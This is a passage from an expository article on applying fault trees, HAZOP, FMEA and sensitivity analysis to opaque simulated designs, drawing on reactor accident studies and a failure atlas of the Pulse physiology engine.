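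Their search could minimise the share of rows a fault tree classifies wrongly, the mismatch between its minimal cut sets and those in the data, and the tree's size. Minimising the first two gave zero error on all six trees, and every other setting left some error on at least one. For a propulsion system, minimising all three found a correct tree in about 20 minutes, while minimising only the misclassified rows took about four hours and did not find one.

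Zero error means the logic is right, but the diagram can still differ from the engineers' version. For the propulsion system, the search found a tree with 14 elements, while the published one had 23. The smaller tree predicts the same failures, but it may leave out intermediate events that show how a fault spreads.

The demand for complete records also made the problem much easier. To find the cut sets, the program lists the rows of the table in which the system failed, takes the one with the fewest events as a cut set, deletes every row that contains those events, and repeats until no rows are left. With complete and error-free records, this already gives the right cut sets, and the evolutionary search mostly finds a compact way to draw them. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues say that complete failure records are virtually impossible to get for complex engineering systems, and that errors in the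 data make the cut sets unreliable.

A good surrogate removes this obstacle when there are few conditions. It can fill a complete table for 13 conditions in eight seconds and for 30 in about 12 days, but it could never fill one for the 324 tiles of an 18×18 layout. Conditions may also cancel each other, as when heat lowers a structure's operating frequency and undersized tiles raise it. The program would then record each condition as a cut set, and its tree would wrongly predict failure when both are present. This error is conservative, because the tree still covers every real failure.

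Someone also has to turn continuous inputs into yes-or-no events. *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data* (2022), a case study of domestic heaters, combines a modified version of Nauta and colleagues' method with C4.5, a standard program that builds decision trees by splitting readings at thresholds. According to the study, a table with only yes-or-no entries misses failure mechanisms that show up in sensor readings.

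### Guidewords as queries

A HAZOP suits a surrogate better than a fault tree does, because each combination of a guideword and a parameter is already a question about inputs. "More heat" means raising the temperature and reading off the result. For the radar amplifier, which fails when it loses more than 3 decibels, part of the worksheet might look like this, with invented figures for the loss:

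| Deviation | Query | Consequence | Cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More heat | 110 °C, other inputs nominal | 2.4 dB, within the limit | | |
| More reflection from the antenna | Worst mismatch, other inputs nominal | 2.1 dB, within the limit | | |
| More heat and more reflection | Sweep both | Fails above 90 °C | | |
| A nearby transmitter as well as the normal signal | None possible, since the surrogate has no such input | | | |

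HAZOP teams usually consider one deviation at a time, which would have missed this amplifier's failure. With four parameters and the guidewords "more" and "less", there are eight single deviations and 24 pairs. Simulating all 32 takes an hour and a half on the slow simulator, and a surrogate can try many values of each. The last row shows that HAZOP can also expose gaps in the simulation, because guidewords such as "as well as" prompt the team to think of influences that nobody included in it.

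The cause column stays empty because the surrogate takes the deviation as its input. This matters little for heat, because the car's engineers can list causes such as a blocked vent, a failed fan or a controller that raises the drive power. But they can't say why heat and reflection together cause so much loss when neither does alone.

The safeguard column is also blank, but the reviewer can test any safeguard that works by limiting an input. Suppose dangerous heat and severe mismatch each occur 1% of the time, independently, so the failure probability is one in 10,000. A cut-out that switches the amplifier off at 85 °C, and fails to act once in 100 demands, reduces this to one in a million if its faults are independent of the other two conditions. She can calculate this from the map without knowing the layout, but the map doesn't suggest safeguards inside the layout, such as changing a metal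 strip so that the heat does no harm.

### Failure modes without parts

FMEA is the hardest of the three to fill in, because it starts from parts. The reviewer can cut an 18×18 layout into 36 blocks of 3×3 tiles and, for each block, simulate removing the metal, filling the block with metal and shrinking every edge. That takes 108 simulations, or a little over five hours, and each one gives a row such as "block 14 solid metal, loss 6 decibels".

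A row like this describes the effect of a change that manufacturing or ageing is unlikely to cause. The blocks are also arbitrary. If a resonant structure lies across a border, the table may show two moderately important blocks instead of one critical structure. If two structures can each do the same job, the table may show no effect for either.

The table would be more meaningful if she listed physical faults instead of regions. Process engineers know that etching can leave every edge slightly narrow, a crack can open across a strip, and a stray particle can bridge a gap. Each fault has a known cause and perhaps a known rate, and she can find its effect by simulation. The grid has 612 borders between neighbouring tiles, so simulating a crack at every border where metal meets metal would take at most 31 hours. Each row would then describe a fault that can happen, though the function column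 would still be empty.

Those 612 simulations cover only one operating condition, and a crack that is harmless at 25 °C may not be at 100 °C. A cracked layout is effectively a different design, so the surrogate of the intact layout does not describe it. Fitting a new surrogate to each cracked layout, at 150 runs apiece, would take 191 days. The alternative is to make the damage an input to the surrogate, which works well for a uniform etching error but less well for a crack that can be in hundreds of places.

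### Searching reactor accidents for the worst case

Nuclear engineers have used behavioural maps in safety studies for years. They use ICSCREAM, a method developed at the French atomic energy commission and EDF, to find the most dangerous conditions in simulations of accidents such as a loss of coolant. They first separate a few scenario inputs, such as the size of the break in a pipe, from the many other uncertain quantities. They run the simulation with all the inputs set at random, use measures of statistical dependence to screen out those with little influence, and fit a Gaussian process to predict the outcome from the rest. Then, for each setting of the scenario inputs, they calculate the probability that the fuel cladding exceeds a high temperature as the other inputs vary, and select the settings with the highest probability for detailed study. The result is close to a completed HAZOP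 row, since it pairs a deviation with a consequence.

In the more recent *A Global Sensitivity Analysis framework for guiding the design improvement*, Marchetti, Di Maio and colleagues go from the map to changes in the design. They studied a proposed plant with four small reactors, cooled by liquid lead and fuelled by molten salt. Nobody has operating experience with such a plant, so they had only a simulator. They drew ten million earthquake scenarios and simulated the 10,000 in which at least one reactor lost coolant, which took 28 hours on a laptop. They counted a reactor as failed if its cladding exceeded 1,244 kelvin.

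They ranked the inputs with an index that measures how far the distribution of the outputs moves when one input becomes known. The index can treat all four reactors' temperatures together and remains usable when inputs are correlated. The three most important inputs were the strength of the earthquake, the initial corrosion of the coolant pipes, and how soon the auxiliary cooling system failed. How long the safety systems lasted mattered more than how quickly they started, so the team recommended making them more reliable rather than faster.

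To find where an input becomes dangerous, they sorted the runs by that input, added up how far each run's temperature was below the average, and looked for the peak of the running total. The peak came at a ground acceleration of 11.61 m/s² for earthquakes and at 317 seconds for the failure of the auxiliary cooling. The peak marks where the output goes from below average to above average, which is not the same as the failure boundary. In the hidden pair, the peak for X₂ would be at 0.99 with unlimited data, but the average output rises by only 0.01 there. In 10,000 runs, about 100 would have X₂ above 0.99, and their average would have a random error of about 0.03, three times the rise.

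Marchetti and colleagues then proposed using a more corrosion-resistant steel for the pipes and adding dampers to absorb the shaking. They simulated 10,000 accidents with the new design, and the first reactor's failure probability fell by about 95%. The remaining failures occurred in stronger earthquakes.

This is the most complete example of a sensitivity analysis leading to safeguards, and it worked because the inputs already described named parts. The design includes an auxiliary cooling system, so the simulator has a variable for when that system fails, and ranking the variable amounts to ranking a row of an FMEA. Ranking tile errors in a pixelated layout would not point to a remedy in the same way.

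The reactor results also depend on the modelling. The first study assumed that maintenance makes equipment as good as new, and found that the plant's age hardly mattered. When the team assumed instead that each service leaves a tenth of the ageing that has built up since the last one, and simulated 1,000 more accidents, age became the most important input. They warn that the analysis may mislead if the simulator is not accurate enough. They also warn that their formula for the dampers came from concrete buildings and is not a basis for a real design.

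### Mapping a physiology simulator

The most thorough recent map of failure modes covers the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulation of the adult body that researchers use to test ventilator settings and generate training data for machine learning. The engine's maintainers say they have not done a formal sensitivity analysis. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) provides one for the inputs that a user sets.

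They varied seven inputs, including heart rate, blood pressure, the volume of each breath and the fraction of oxygen in the air. They simulated a male and a female body, each healthy and with three severities of acute respiratory distress syndrome, and ran 20 Morris paths of eight points for each of these eight combinations. That makes 160 runs per combination and 1,280 in total. Before they looked at any sensitivities, a program labelled every run that the simulator rejected or failed to complete, that gave an implausible result, or that never settled.

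Only 663 runs, or 52%, had no label. No run had its inputs rejected, but 20 crashed, 126 gave implausible values and 530 did not settle, with some runs in two groups. In the unlabelled runs, the three most influential inputs typically accounted for 93% of each output's total sensitivity.

Excluding the labelled runs also hid the influence of the oxygen fraction. A Morris effect compares two neighbouring runs, and the team used a pair only if neither run was labelled. For healthy lungs, every pair that changed the oxygen fraction included a labelled run, so that input had no score. When the team admitted runs whose only fault was failing to settle, the oxygen fraction ranked as the most influential input on blood oxygen. A reviewer who discards failed runs before computing sensitivities may therefore miss the input most closely linked to the failures.

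The team had also set a rule in advance for when the screening was not enough. For the three leading inputs in each case, they divided the spread of each input's effects by their average size. A ratio of 0.6 or more suggests a curved response or an interaction, and would trigger a variance-based analysis with a budget of 1,500 extra runs. The ratio reached 0.6 for 72 of 144 inputs, and the analysis needed 6,144 runs. The team reported this and did not run the analysis. The trigger was also unstable. Only 23 of the 72 inputs stayed above 0.6 when the team allowed for sampling error, and when they repeated one case with new random paths, one ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.55.

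Fixing a rule in advance is good practice because it prevents an analyst from deciding afterwards that the interactions look unimportant. In this study, applying the rule also showed that screening seven inputs can leave open whether they act together, which an analyst needs to know to build a fault tree.

### Whether a fix moves the failure elsewhere

Nanini and colleagues tried to correct three of the problems they found, and reran the affected cases each time:

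| Problem | Change | Improvement | What remained or appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volume of each breath kept oscillating | A fixed pressure trigger for each breath | 78% of 64 reruns became steady | Suppressed much of the natural variation in breathing that Pulse models |
| Blood oxygen was still rising when recording stopped | Recording for 300 seconds, not 120 | 40 of 44 healthy-lung reruns settled | Six of the 44 ran away numerically, and three of those counted as settled |
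| The simulation crashed, only for the male body | A lower blood volume | Crashes fell from 20 to none | Eight of the 20 still had another label |

The original map did not predict the right-hand column. The longer recordings exposed a fault that most of the shorter ones ended too early to show. The team found the remedy for the crashes partly by reading Pulse's source code, which calculates blood volume from body weight alone, and then by changing the volume directly. They say this shows that a lower volume is enough to prevent the crashes, but not why the calculation fails.

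A map describes one version of a design. The atlas covers version 4.3.1 of Pulse, and its results may not carry over to version 4.4.0, which revised the physiology models. Similarly, if a reviewer of the amplifier widens a strip of metal to reduce the loss at 90 °C, the result is a new layout. Rerunning the old failure points would show whether the old failures are gone, but not whether the wider strip has created a resonance at 40 °C.

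When a design has few inputs, the engineer can make another map after changing it. A new surrogate of the four-input amplifier takes 150 runs, or seven and a half hours, so trying 20 possible fixes takes about six days. She could also make the width of the strip a fifth input and map a family of designs at once. Someone who understood the mechanism could rule out most of the 20 fixes without running anything, and would know which parts of the old analysis still held after the change.

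A safeguard outside the layout, such as a thermal cut-out, changes which conditions the amplifier is exposed to but not how it responds to them, so the existing map stays valid. This is a strong practical reason to protect an opaque design from outside rather than modify it.

### What regulators accept

Regulators already accept evidence from simulations whose inputs vary at random, above all in nuclear power. The US rule on emergency core cooling, 10 CFR 50.46, lets applicants use realistic simulations if they account for the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. It also requires them to consider enough accidents of different sizes and locations to be confident they have covered the most severe. A method like ICSCREAM helps with that second requirement. Marchetti and colleagues describe sensitivity analysis as an integral part of these methods, but they say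 that their critical values have no direct link to acceptance criteria.

According to Nanini and colleagues, medical frameworks for judging a model's credibility include sensitivity analysis and clear limits on where the model applies, and also require comparison with measured data. The atlas makes no such comparison, so a green square on its colour-coded map doesn't mean that the simulated physiology is right. The team presents the map as a guide to which results need checking first.

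In both fields, the map supports an analysis that gets its structure from other sources. The nuclear applicant has a list of accidents, a limit on cladding temperature and a plant made of named systems. European machinery law's duty to document risks may leave more room for a design without a parts list. A reviewer could submit the surrogate's cut sets, the completed HAZOP rows and a list of physical faults with their simulated effects. She would have to explain why the function column is blank, and the case would be easier to accept if a conventional safeguard covered the same hazard.
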